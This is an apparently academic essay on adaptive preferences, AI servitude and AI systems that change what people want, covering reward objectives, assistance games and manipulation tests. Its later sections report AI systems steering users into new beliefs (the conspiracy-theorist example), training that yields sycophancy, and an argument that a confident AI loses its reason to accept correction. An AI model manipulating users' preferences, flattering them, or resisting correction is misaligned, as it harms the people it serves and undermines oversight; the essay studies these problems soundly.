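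Sticking to a goal also doesn't show that it was a good one to adopt. Suppose the madman who wants a nuclear war knows he will feel pity for a few minutes when he reaches the button, and that his old desire will then return. If he is naive, he will go to the button and spare everyone. If he is sophisticated, he will set a timer to press it for him, and if he is resolute, he will press it despite his pity. Bratman's concern with regret also seems to favour pressing it, because the madman would later regret not having done so. Bratman allows that regret can be misguided, and this regret surely would be, but we can say so only because we already think the war is not worth wanting.

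## Do preferences shaped by limited options deserve to be satisfied?

Many people have goals they would not have formed with more options. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) starts from the fable of a starving fox who can't reach some ripe grapes and declares them sour. A utilitarian who cares only about satisfying wants would see no harm in denying the fox the grapes, since he no longer wants them. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his preferences can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster calls preferences that adjust to what is possible "adaptive preferences".

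In the fable the fox has a false belief, which Hume could criticise. A harder case is a fox who knows the grapes are sweet but loses his taste for sweet things. He has no false belief about the grapes, and he can satisfy every desire he has left.

Elster contrasts the fox with people who reshape their desires on purpose, a process he calls character planning. The preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes* mentions Stoics and Buddhists, who want to have desires that fit the world. The fox has no such aim, and a drive changes his desires "behind his back". Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, notes two further differences that Elster describes. Adaptation tends to go further than the situation requires, and it usually works by belittling what is out of reach, while planners learn to appreciate what they have.

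### Contentment among the deprived

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum retells Sen's example of a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. In the survey, 45.6% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were usually worse off in health and nutrition. Sen concluded that people who quietly accept deprivation report less dissatisfaction than their situation warrants. Nussbaum adds that privileged people may complain more when they lose someone who looked after them, so the widows' adaptation may not explain the whole gap.

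Nussbaum also met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They didn't think of themselves as malnourished until a government programme began to teach them about health. Afterwards they demanded clean water and electricity, and wouldn't have chosen to go back to their old way of life. Another woman, Jayamma, worked at a brick kiln that paid women less for heavier work and denied them promotion. She didn't protest, because she took it for granted that nothing would change. Unlike Elster's fox, which once wanted the grapes, many of these women had never known anything better. As Nussbaum reads them, Elster's account covers only desires that people have given up, while Sen's also covers preferences formed by lifelong habit.

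### Resigned and coherent

Suppose Leela carries bricks at a kiln where only men may mould or stack them. At eighteen she preferred moulding to stacking and stacking to carrying. Ten years later she prefers carrying to moulding. If her other preferences haven't changed, her preferences are now circular. Strohmaier and Messerli point out in *Preference Change* that transitivity can limit how preferences change and even prompt further changes. But it doesn't settle which preference Leela should revise. She could go back to her old ranking, or she could put carrying first, moulding second and stacking last. If she gives these jobs utilities of 1, 0.4 and 0, in that order, and ranks lotteries by their expected utility, she satisfies all four axioms.

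Adaptation may even protect people from money pumps. Someone who prefers whichever of the city or the country they live in will never pay to move back and forth, whereas someone who always prefers the other place will keep paying to move, just as the academic kept paying the dean. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, the economist von Weizsäcker (2014) considers preferences that depend on past consumption. He calls them adaptive if, roughly, people come to favour what they are used to. He proves that a series of changes that each look like an improvement at the time can lead in a circle if and only if the preferences are not adaptive. Von Weizsäcker has also argued that adaptive preferences help people survive by making them harder to exploit.

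Leela's employer gets heavy work from her for low pay, but he isn't running a money pump, because she already has the job at the kiln that she now ranks highest. If the threat of money pumps favours either of her rankings, it favours the resigned one.

### Three tests

Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, describes how Elster goes beyond a "thin" theory of rationality to a "broad" one, which also covers whether preferences are rational. Philosophers have tried to judge preferences adapted to limited options by their history, by whether the person would endorse them on reflection, and by whether what the person prefers is bad for them.

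Elster looks at how a desire arose. He thinks that autonomy is to desires what good judgement is to beliefs, but he doesn't define it, and settles for calling a desire autonomous if no suspect process produced it. Colburn objects that we can't tell which processes are suspect until we know what autonomy is. Unconscious processes can't all be suspect, because hunger arises unconsciously and nobody thinks it threatens autonomy. We also can't count a desire as autonomous just because a higher-order preference shaped it. For example, the philosopher Marilyn Friedman describes an oppressed wife whose wish to be obedient unconsciously suppresses her reluctance to wash the dishes.

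Colburn's own test is whether the influence is covert, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. A fox who admitted that he despised the grapes only because they were too high would probably struggle to keep despising them. But a Buddhist can explain exactly why his desires changed and still keep the new ones.

Nussbaum thinks Elster is too suspicious of adaptation. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and many short people would once have liked to be basketball stars. Most people with such ambitions adjust them to what they can achieve, without deliberate planning, and are often better off for it.

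The endorsement test handles these cases more easily, since few adults regret having given up basketball. The philosopher Donald Bruckner uses a similar test, in which whether an adaptive preference is rational and worth pursuing depends on how the person who has it appraises it. It is hard to decide how much reflection such a test should require, because people may endorse almost anything if they reflect only a little, but nobody could pass if they had to know everything relevant.

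Richard Brandt proposed a demanding version, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy". On his account, a desire is rational if it would survive repeated reflection on the facts, with no pressure from authority and no language that expresses values. One of his examples is a wealthy man who grew up poor and still eats stale bread to save money. Brandt expected that the man's exaggerated desire to save would fade once he understood where it came from. Nussbaum replies that we can't call the desire exaggerated without some view about how much money matters. Brandt also wanted to remove attitudes that people acquire only because their culture teaches them, such as contempt for garbage collectors. Nussbaum points out that this might remove a passion for justice too.

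Nussbaum therefore judges preferences partly by their objects. She thinks giving up hope of clean water is worse than giving up hope of singing opera because people have a right to clean water. This requires a theory of what people are entitled to, but Nussbaum still gives weight to what they want. The women in Andhra Pradesh were glad of the changes once they had them, and this counts in the theory's favour.

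To compare the tests, suppose that Leela lost interest in moulding too gradually to notice, and that carrying bricks is ruining her back. When a visitor suggests that the kiln's rule has shaped her wishes, she thinks it over, decides that it hasn't, and says she is happy with her preference. The first row of the table gives the results for this case, and the other rows change some of its details.

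| Leela's story | Free of covert influence? | Endorsed on reflection? | Not seriously bad for her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She lost interest without knowing why, and carrying is ruining her back | No | Yes | No |
| She knowingly taught herself to prefer carrying, and it is ruining her back | Yes | Yes | No |
| She lost interest without knowing why, but carrying is safe and well paid | No | Yes | Yes |
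| She knowingly taught herself to prefer carrying, which is safe and well paid, but now thinks she gave up too easily | Yes | No | Yes |

We could make the endorsement test stricter by requiring Leela to accept the truth about her history. She might then fail it in the first row, but only because it would now include part of the history test. No such change helps in the second row, where Leela understands her desires perfectly and still has a bad back. Sen thinks such deprivations matter in themselves, whether or not the person minds them.

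### Making the best of bad options

People who challenge preferences like Leela's are often accused of telling women what is good for them. Bruckner thinks we should presume that adaptive preferences are rational, and he thinks many of the ones philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are worth pursuing. He also rejects the criticism that someone who aims very low to avoid disappointment wastes their life.

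The philosopher Serene Khader has a different reason for caution, according to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Khader denies that adaptive preferences have to be irrational or unconscious. She defines them as preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people form in conditions that don't favour flourishing, and that we believe people might be persuaded to change if they examined them and had better conditions.

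Outsiders can easily misapply such a definition. One of Khader's examples is a woman who risks HIV because refusing unprotected sex would anger her husband, on whom she depends for income and physical safety. Her choice shows only how she ranks the options she has. Teaching her to value her health would be pointless, because she already does. Outsiders may also mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one. Khader therefore wants them to start with only a vague idea of flourishing and work out the details with the people concerned.

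The reviewer asks why we should call such a preference adaptive if the only problem is the woman's options. The objection seems right about this woman, but it doesn't settle what to do about Leela, who would turn down a better job if someone offered it. Bruckner's test supports leaving Leela's preference alone, since she endorses it. Khader's supports talking to her about it and trying to improve her conditions. Khader admits that people who really don't prefer to flourish are a hard case for her view.

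### An assistant that learns from choices

An AI that infers what people want from what they choose can make the mistake Khader describes. Suppose an assistant helps Leela find work, and for ten years she has applied only for carrying jobs. She may always have liked carrying best, she may want to mould but know that the kiln would not hire her as a moulder, or she may once have wanted to mould and stopped wanting to. She would have applied for the same jobs in all three cases, so if the assistant began by giving each explanation a probability of one third, it should still do so after ten years. If it failed to account for moulding being closed to her, it would become more and more confident that she disliked moulding.

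A real offer of a moulding job would help, because Leela would take it if she still wanted to mould. But she would refuse it whether she had always preferred carrying or had only come to prefer it. To tell these two cases apart, the assistant would have to learn about her past or let her try moulding, and a trial might change her preference instead of revealing it.

Some critics worry that personalised AI advisers will treat injustices as personal challenges. An assistant that taught Leela to lift bricks more safely would be useful, but it would do nothing about the rule that keeps her from moulding them.

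### AI that wants to serve

Designers may one day be able to choose an AI's desires. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends building robots as intelligent as people that want to do our chores. He accepts that they would be persons and that enslaving them would be wrong, but he thinks slavery requires forcing someone to work against their will. A robot that loved the smell of fresh laundry would want to do yours. Petersen compares this to throwing a stick for a retriever, which doesn't wrong the dog even though breeders shaped it to enjoy fetching.

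Petersen defends this only for robots that have such desires from the start, and thinks it would be wrong to give them to an existing person against that person's will. The usual objection is that it would then be acceptable to engineer human servants too. Petersen also feels that this would be wrong, but can't find an explanation that applies to robots as well. Doing laundry may be less fulfilling than studying philosophy, but a laundry robot need not take a philosopher's place, and Petersen doubts that adding one more contented life makes the world worse.

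Bales (2024) disagrees in *Against Willing Servitude*, even after making the case as favourable to servitude as possible. The AIs in question matter morally, think about as well as people, enjoy their work, never do anything immoral and could leave at any time. They have no desires unrelated to serving. Bales argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, partly because of what they want. Such an AI wants to vacuum only because someone wants a clean room. Bales compares it to a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see, and who seems to lack self-respect. Bales also objects to the origin of the AI's desires, because its makers gave it these desires for their own benefit and left it with no others that could lead it to change.

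The first of these objections doesn't apply to Petersen's laundry robot, as Bales acknowledges. The robot wants clean laundry for its own sake and would presumably go on wanting it if everyone switched to disposable clothes. So Bales's case against building the robot has to rest on its origin. In response to the comparison with retrievers, Bales says that the dogs have many desires of their own and are much less sophisticated than people.

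Petersen's defenders could say that the servant can't complain, since it would not exist if it had not been made to serve. Bales answers that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. A couple who had a child in order to sell it into slavery would act wrongly even if the child's life was better than no life. This is a good reply to the principle that an act is wrong only if it leaves someone worse off, but unlike the AI servant, a human slave will want things that slavery prevents. Bales thinks that having no independent desires makes the AI even less autonomous. This depends on theories of autonomy that take a person's history and relationships into account, which Bales assumes and other philosophers dispute.

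The three tests also give different results for this AI. It could know exactly why it wants to serve, so it would pass Colburn's test as stated, but it would fail under Bales's stricter view of its history. It would also endorse its desires. Whether those desires are bad for it depends on whether Bales is right that autonomy is good for every sophisticated agent.

Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, want human-level AIs to be free to explore values other than those we might impose. They particularly object to giving such an AI a desire to sacrifice itself cheerfully for its creators. Petersen also thinks that a robot that reasoned its way out of loving laundry must be free to stop doing it. But Bales notes that an AI that pursues only what people want is less likely to harm them, which gives designers a reason to limit this freedom.

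### Choosing a standard

If the designers of Leela's assistant have it satisfy whatever preferences they find, they take a side by treating her contentment as settling the matter. They need a standard from outside the theory of rational choice. How a preference formed is not enough to judge it by, since people give up many hopeless ambitions without noticing and are better off for it. Leela's endorsement of her preference is not enough either, because the kiln's rule may have shaped the beliefs she uses to judge it. The assistant therefore needs at least a short list of things that are bad for almost anyone, such as injury, hunger and violence. Khader's requirement of basic flourishing and Nussbaum's theory of what people are entitled to are both close to this.

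The assistant should use this list to decide when to look further, but not to overrule Leela. If she had lost interest in opera, it could take her word for it. Because she is accepting an injury, it should find out whether a better option is closed to her, tell her about any kiln that hires women as moulders, and let her decide. Nussbaum likewise wants governments to make sure people are able to live well, but not to require them to do so. If Leela tries moulding and still prefers to carry bricks, the assistant should help her find carrying work.

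Designers can't ask an AI which desires it wants before they build it. If they ask afterwards, an AI made to serve willingly will approve of the desires they gave it. They therefore have to decide beforehand what would make its life good.

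## What should an AI pursue when it can change what people want?

Leela's assistant might change her preferences just by letting her try another job. Other systems, which people use every day and which choose what they see, have many more opportunities to change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing people's feeds changed the emotions they expressed. In another experiment, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American election followed the news less, but became less polarised and reported greater well-being.

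A system built to give people what they want can succeed either by finding things they like or by getting them to like what it offers. A change in preferences is called endogenous when the choice we are evaluating helps cause it.

### A target that moves

Suppose an app can show a reader either news or short video clips. The reader values a day of news at 6 and a day of clips at 4. The app can also steer the reader towards clips, after which they would value clips at 10 and news still at 6. If the app leaves the reader's tastes alone and shows news, it scores 6. If it steers the reader and shows clips, it scores 4 by their initial preferences and 10 by their later ones.

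With a fixed target, we can measure both options by the same standard. Here the app's choice changes the standard, so an instruction to satisfy the reader's preferences leaves open which score to use. We could compromise by giving the initial preferences a weight of w and the later ones a weight of 1 − w. Steering then scores

4w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 6w.

Leaving the reader alone scores 6 for any value of w, because their preferences stay the same. Steering scores higher whenever w is below 2/3. An app that gave both sets of preferences equal weight would steer, because steering would score 7.

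If we halve the numbers for the steered reader, clips are worth 5 and news is worth 3. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, these numbers represent the same preferences as 10 and 6. But steering now scores 4w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − w, which is below 6 for any weight w, so the app decides not to steer even though nothing about the reader has changed.

Expected utility theory doesn't supply the weight or a common scale. Its axioms apply to the preferences someone has at one time, and the reader can satisfy them both before and after the steering. Setting w at 1 would stop the app from steering, but the app would then ignore every later change of mind, including those it didn't cause.

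### How preferences change

Some economists would deny that the reader's basic preferences have changed. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that people's tastes are stable and that only their information and circumstances vary. On this view, people who follow fashion always want social distinction, and they keep learning which clothes now provide it. If every case were like this, the app could aim at those stable tastes. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that inventing hidden tastes to explain every case can be as arbitrary as assuming that tastes change. The theory also does not easily explain new preferences that have physical causes, such as growing up or becoming pregnant.

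Some models of preference change start from one changed preference and derive what else must change with it. Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff, for example, propose that a person should keep as many of their other preferences as consistency allows. Other models are meant to explain why the first preference changed. Franz Dietrich and Christian List trace it to a change in which features of the options motivate the person. A student might prefer medicine to physics when thinking about which course has the better professor, but physics to medicine when thinking about which has more mathematics. If this is right, an app could change what people prefer just by directing their attention.

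Strohmaier and Messerli's own model concerns how firmly people hold a preference, which can differ from how strong the preference is. Most people only slightly prefer having 1,010 dollars to having 1,000, but it might take a religious conversion to reverse that preference. They call this firmness "commitment", which here means neither acting on a principle nor binding oneself to a plan. In their example, two medical students, Doyle and Paris, both prefer medicine to physics, and both experience a patient's death with an intensity of 7. Doyle switches to physics because he holds his preference with a firmness of 6, while Paris stays in medicine because she holds hers with a firmness of 8.

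When an experience conflicts with several preferences, the model selects the consistent new ranking for which the preferences given up have the lowest total firmness. The person adopts this ranking only if the experience is at least as intense as that total. Strohmaier and Messerli accept that nobody has yet tested whether people change this way. They also think the rule makes sense as a standard of rationality, because someone who changed degree after every minor bad experience would never graduate.

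However, the rule applies regardless of who arranged the experience. An app with data on how firmly its reader preferred news could look for a run of clips just intense enough to reverse the preference. A good model of how people change would be as useful to a developer who wanted to steer them as to one who wanted to avoid steering them.

### Counting past and future selves

Pettigrew objected to strict resoluteness because it gives earlier preferences too much control. He proposes weighing preferences held at different times by treating a person's past, present and future selves as a group and taking a weighted average of their utilities. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this with Anne, who is deciding whether to settle down with a child or keep travelling.

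| | Weight | Settling down | Travelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past Anne | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Present Anne | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Future Anne | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Anne should keep travelling. But suppose Anne has two possible future selves, who share the future's weight equally, and one of them would value settling down at 5 instead of 2. The average value of settling down then rises to 1.85, so Anne should have the child.

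Pettigrew thinks a person's past and future selves should usually count for more the more closely they are connected to the present self through shared memories, beliefs and values. He also thinks past selves deserve some weight because the present self benefits from their sacrifices. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs disagrees and thinks people should simply maximise expected utility by their present beliefs and preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that this is enough when people are in conflict with their future selves. For example, a man who loves his work might resent that he will one day want to retire and go fishing, so he might save less money to make sure he can't.

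Averaging requires a common scale, since halving the numbers that represent one future Anne's utilities could reverse the decision. Pettigrew replies that people understand their own past and future selves much better than they understand other people. This is plausible for Anne this year and next, but less so for a reader whom an app has changed over years. Past utilities can also be hard to recover. A mother may remember that childbirth was painful but not how the pain felt.

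The weights are the most serious problem. Pettigrew thinks rationality places few strict limits on them, so he appeals to a looser idea of reasonable weights that includes moral considerations. Strohmaier and Messerli hesitate to make a theory of instrumental rationality depend on such considerations.

Anne can choose her own weights, but if an app averages its reader's selves, its designers choose them, and they may earn more from clips than from news. Giving less weight to selves with different values would protect the reader somewhat, because a heavily steered self would get little weight. But an app could steer in small steps and recalculate the weights every morning. Each day's reader would then be very similar to the previous day's, and the protection would mostly disappear.

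### Eight objectives for an AI

Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order a burger. If the assistant refuses, it holds her to her earlier plan, as a resolute agent would hold itself to its own. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might instead learn to soothe her worries about her health, so that she eats badly and feels fine about it.

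Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use this example to introduce a mathematical model of the problem. Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state s and takes an action a, which leads to a new state s′ and earns a reward R(s, a, s′). The reward function R never changes. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their judgement. The AI's action can now change both the world and the person, with probabilities

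T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

and R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward as someone in cognitive state θ would judge it. An objective for the AI must specify which θ judges each step. If one policy is best according to every θ the person could reach, the choice doesn't matter. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the situation "normatively ambiguous". They compare eight objectives.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
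|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | The AI makes people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The AI holds people to old preferences |
| Natural shifts | The judgement the person would have had at each step without the AI | The AI can't aim at improvements beyond those, and may still cause bad changes |
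| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the AI must not alter how their preferences develop | The AI can often do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's at each step, with no planning ahead | The AI is less capable and may still influence people |
| Privileged reward | That of one cognitive state the designers consider correct | The designers may choose badly |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state the person could reach must rate the AI at least as well as inaction | The AI can often do nothing |

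One of their examples is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but once he believes them he rates each further showing at 100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, more than the AI would get by leaving him alone. An AI that maximises real-time reward will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks have roughly this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

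Using Bob's initial judgement would protect him only if the AI meets him before he believes the theories. If he already believes them, the AI will keep supplying them, and if he stops, it will try to make him believe them again. This objective can also change people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which a man, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. An AI that follows his initial preferences will make him become a poet and remain one, though he will rate every step of that life at −10.

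The final-reward objective resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers and training favours the ones they prefer. People may prefer an answer because it is better, or because it flatters them and hides its faults. Carroll and colleagues think this may help explain why chatbots are often sycophantic.

Making an AI plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives. Suppose that steering the news reader causes 100 units of annoyance at first, and that the reader then enjoys each day 4 units more than before. The added enjoyment makes up for the annoyance after 25 days, so an app that plans a week ahead has no incentive to steer the reader, while one that plans a year ahead does. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar general result for simple cases where a person can change only once and can't change back. If the change raises the average reward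 by enough, an AI that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will cause it. But short planning can also do harm. Clickbait gets clicks at first but eventually loses people's trust, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning.

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, allows the AI to influence a person only if every version of that person would rate the result at least as well as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. It forbids the app to steer the news reader, who initially prefers news, and the AI to convert Bob. But it would also forbid the AI to cure a converted Bob, because the Bob who believes the theories would object. Inaction can also be hard to define for a system like a news feed, which has to show people something.

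Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story can reverse our reaction to the same mathematics. Suppose Bob is a heavy drinker and the AI can encourage him to attend a support group. He hates the idea beforehand, is glad of the encouragement once he is sober, and returns to drinking and hating the idea if the encouragement stops. The numbers could be exactly the same as in the conspiracy case, but most of us would want the AI to influence him here. A rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so it will get one of them wrong.

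Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct objective when preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

Later work extends the problem to whole societies. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that alignment methods often assume values don't change, either by adopting a fixed set or by aiming at whatever a user seems to prefer now. But a society's values shift as generations replace one another and conditions change. An AI that permanently aimed at today's norms could do to a society what the initial-reward objective does to Bob.

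### How steady are people's moral preferences?

Carroll and colleagues assume that we know what a person wants at each moment and how the AI's actions would change it. In practice, people's answers vary even when nobody is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this variation in *Moral Change or Noise?*

Participants decided which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and whether they had committed violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices in each session, with up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the facts so that people would not recognise the repeated pairs. Of the 1,410 people who took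 part, the researchers analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed it more often when some facts favoured one patient and some the other. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Random slips should be equally common however much time has passed, so some people probably changed how they decided.

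Unsteady people were also harder to predict. When the researchers trained a neural network on each person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both.

Some participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. An AI should probably ignore this change if they were getting tired, but should follow it if they were working out what mattered to them. Their choices would look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers also need to learn people's reasons.

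These results matter for measuring an AI's influence, although the participants were not doctors, the patients were not real, and two weeks is a short time. If as many as a fifth of people's answers change without an AI's influence, a developer can't attribute every change to the AI and would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it. Even an AI that aims only at people's initial preferences will be partly pursuing random variation in their answers.

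### Can we recognise manipulation without judging values?

In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation. They say the distinction should take account of people's meta-preferences and their "preference-change preferences", which concern how their preferences form. For instance, someone might be happy to become a jazz fan by going to concerts with friends but object to becoming one through subliminal messages.

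They collect several tests from other writers but leave future research to settle when changing someone's preferences is acceptable. Colburn asks whether the influence is covert. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls influence manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The economist Richard Thaler wants those who influence behaviour to make it easier for people to do what is good for them.

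Thaler's test plainly requires a view about what is good for people. The other two concern how the influence works, so they look more neutral. But parents who sing to their babies give them a taste for music without engaging any capacity for reflection, and few people would call that manipulation. We excuse the parents partly because we think music is good for children. The app could announce that its feed will gradually give people a taste for clips, and a reader could think about this and agree. The app would then pass both tests, but someone who thinks citizens should follow the news might still object.

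An AI could instead follow each person's preferences about how their wants change. This has the advantage of letting people judge for themselves. But an AI can influence these preferences too, so its designers would still have to decide which version the AI should follow.

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will inevitably influence people's preferences, and propose to govern how. Their AI tries to improve people's well-being within five limits:

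- Inner coherence: it must not create too much conflict between people's short-term wants and their longer-term goals and values.
- Reflective endorsement: people must not seriously regret what happened when they look back at the end.
- Bounded influence: it must not move people's preferences too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- Epistemic integrity: it must not add to the factual errors on which people's preferences depend.
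- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is about what people want, the more it should keep their options open.

These limits can distinguish the two stories about Bob. Epistemic integrity forbids the AI to convince him of false conspiracy theories but allows it to recommend a support group. This limit can tell the cases apart because it depends on which beliefs are true, as well as on how Bob would rate the results.

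But the limit on false beliefs doesn't help the news reader, who can come to love clips without believing anything false. The reader may also approve of the change afterwards and feel no inner conflict. Much then depends on the limit on influence. Suppose the app raises the value the reader places on clips by 1 unit a week, from 4 to 10, and that value would otherwise have stayed at 4. Kanwal and Tran add up the gap between the raised value and the original one each week, which gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 over six weeks. A limit of 20 would forbid this and a limit of 25 would allow it, and the mathematics doesn't determine which limit to choose.

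A music teacher who gave a pupil a love of Bach at the same rate would also score 21. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational AI with a human tutor instead of with no intervention, so that ordinary teaching would not count against it. This is sensible, but choosing that comparison already assumes that a tutor's influence is acceptable. They also recognise that comparing an AI with no intervention is inadequate when people's preferences are already on a harmful course, as in addiction. The same could be true of Leela, whose preferences adapted to the kiln's rule. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their limits reflect value judgements and that other sets are possible.

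None of these proposals separates legitimate from illegitimate influence without a value judgement, but some judgements are much less controversial than others. People who disagree about how to live still mostly object to being deceived or secretly steered, so designers can forbid both without deciding whether news is better than clips. They would still have to decide whether to allow an app that openly and honestly teaches its readers to prefer clips, and that depends on how much it matters that people follow the news.

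## How can an AI's objectives be specified if rationality does not supply them?

Developers can't wait for philosophers to settle such questions, because an AI that people use will influence them one way or another. Suppose fourteen-year-old Ben has ten algebra problems due tomorrow and asks his study assistant for the answers. He has also told it that he wishes he cared more about maths. If it gives him answers every evening, he will probably come to depend on them, but if it gives him hints, he may start to like the subject. OpenAI has already had to make this kind of choice, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT refusing to do teenagers’ homework is exactly how AI should behave* concerns a ChatGPT feature that declines teenagers' requests to do their homework.

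The designers of Ben's assistant could have it learn what he wants, follow norms for tutors, or follow a written set of principles. They could also deliberately leave it without certain preferences.

### Learning what a person wants

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced the assistance game, a mathematical form of Russell's idea that machines should stay uncertain about what people want. A person and an AI share one reward function, R_θ, where θ now stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the AI starts with a probability for each possible θ, updates these probabilities as it watches the person, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The approach keeps expected utility theory and has the person supply the utility function.

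Uncertainty about what a person wants gives an AI a reason to ask. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that Ben cares more about learning than about finishing quickly. If giving him the answers has a value of 0, giving him hints has a value of 6 if he cares more about learning and −4 if he doesn't.

- Giving hints without asking is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−4) = 2.
- Asking, and then doing what he says, is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.6.

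Asking is better because Ben can prevent the assistant's mistake. The same reasoning would lead it to let him switch it off.

But the 3.6 figure assumes that Ben's reply matches what he wants. At nine in the evening, he might ask for the answers half the time even if he cared more about learning. Asking is then worth only 0.6 × 0.5 × 6 = 1.8, so the assistant gives him hints without asking.

To learn from Ben's behaviour at all, the assistant needs a rule connecting wants to choices. The usual one, as Tan and colleagues explain, is "Boltzmann rationality", on which the probability that someone makes choice c is proportional to

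exp(β × EU(c)),

where β measures how reliably they choose what they prefer. If Ben picks answers over hints nine times out of ten, then β multiplied by the difference in utility is ln 9, or about 2.2. With β = 1, he values answers 2.2 more than hints. With β = −1, he values hints 2.2 more than answers and regularly picks what he likes less. The second explanation is silly, but it fits his choices exactly as well as the first. Tan and colleagues cite work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule it out either.

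Designers therefore have to assume something about when people choose well. They must decide whether Ben's request for answers when he is tired expresses what he wants or is a lapse from it. Ben sincerely wants the answers and also sincerely wishes he were different, so the designers have to draw on their own values to decide.

The most serious objection is that the assistant's uncertainty runs out. If it becomes 99% sure that Ben cares more about learning, giving hints without asking is worth 5.90 and asking is worth 5.94, even if he always replies accurately. Asking is then no longer worthwhile if annoying him lowers its value by 0.1. Yudkowsky has argued that an AI that has learned all it can from people has no further reason to let them correct it, even if it has learned the wrong thing.

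Defenders reply that an AI that knows what people want doesn't need correcting, and that designers can prevent false certainty by starting with a very wide range of possibilities. A wide range works only if it includes the truth. In the basic version of the game, θ never changes, so no evidence would lead the assistant to consider that it is changing Ben's wants. If designers let θ change, the assistant may gain an incentive to make Ben easier to please.

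### Norms for a role

Tan and colleagues think the trouble starts with treating alignment as preference satisfaction. They call this outlook "preferentist" and divide it into four claims:

- People approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
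- An AI aligned with one person maximises the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
- An AI aligned with many people maximises the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

They dispute the claim about how people choose, arguing that people construct preferences from reasons and values. Ben probably has no ranking of hints and answers stored in his head. He may think about whether copying is cheating, or whether his teacher will be disappointed. A reward function fitted to his choices leaves those reasons out, so it can't predict what he will do when they no longer apply. For example, if he dislikes hints only because the last ones were condescending, more respectful hints would change his mind.

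The claim about serving one person assumes that the person's preferences stay the same over time, cover every choice, and don't depend on context or other people. Ben's preferences meet none of these conditions. He wants different things in class and on the night before a deadline, and he also wants his friends not to think he is slow.

Combining several people's preferences involves another choice. Suppose that Ben, his mother and his teacher rate three ways of helping him, and that we can compare their ratings.

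| | Ben | Mother | Teacher | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 10 | 4 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Hints only | 1 | 7 | 10 | 18 | 1 |
| Hints, then a worked solution | 5 | 6 | 5 | 16 | 5 |

If the assistant maximises the total, it gives hints only. If it makes the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible, it adds a worked solution. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* that the behaviour of such methods depends strongly on the formula for combining preferences. They also discuss people who misreport their preferences to influence the result. Ben could do this by rating hints at −10. The total for hints only would then fall to 7, and he would get the worked solution he prefers.

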